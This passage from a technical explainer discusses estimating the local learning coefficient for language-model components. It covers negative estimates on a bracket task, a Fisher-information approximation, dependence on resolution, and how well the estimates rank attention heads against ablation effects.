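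The negative values arose because the gradient steps trained the model on the brackets and lowered its loss. The checkpoint was therefore not a minimum of this loss, and *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) gives being at a minimum as the condition for a positive estimate. Pythia had learned from general text and predicted only 59.5% of the closing brackets correctly, so it had plenty of room to improve. Urdshals and colleagues used text from Pythia's own training data, a different sampler and stronger localisation, and most of their estimates rose smoothly during training. The failure on brackets shows that standard settings can produce meaningless numbers, but it does not show that the estimates from Urdshals and colleagues are wrong.

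Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the loss with the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. The checkpoint is then an exact minimum, whatever the task. They also discard draws that change the predictions too much. Close to the checkpoint, the estimate for a component is almost exactly

½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ),

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of its Fisher information matrix, r is the typical size of the random changes to the weights, and τ plays the role of nβ. A direction with a large eigenvalue counts as ½ and a direction with a tiny one as almost zero. The correction for higher-order effects was only 0.03% of the typical estimate at τr² = 10,000. At this scale, then, the learning coefficient added almost nothing to what the Fisher information matrix already contained.

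### Is there a single number to estimate?

The learning coefficient is a limit, so estimates close to it would level off as τ increased. Ji and colleagues found no plateau. Between τr² = 10⁴ and 10⁶, the estimate grew roughly as the 0.6th power of τr², or about fourfold for each tenfold increase, because more small eigenvalues contributed. The estimate therefore describes how many directions matter at a chosen resolution, and one should report that resolution with it.

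Dependence on scale is not necessarily a defect, because finite data also have limited resolution. Urdshals and colleagues note that the preferred solution can change as the sample size n grows. The posterior favours the solution with the smallest value of roughly nℓ + λ log n, where ℓ is the solution's loss. Suppose a simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher than a complex one's, and its λ is 3 lower. The posterior favours the simple solution until n reaches about 2,300 and the complex one after that. They caution that this theory covers Bayesian learning, and that the evidence for similar transitions in ordinary training is empirical.

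Estimates at a fixed resolution can still help compare parts of a network. At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues ranked all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks by estimated LLC and by how much the model's predictions changed when they removed each one. The rank correlation was 0.64 on synthetic brackets but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. On the synthetic task, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the trace of the Fisher information matrix, so a researcher who only wants this ranking can compute the trace instead of estimating the LLC by sampling.
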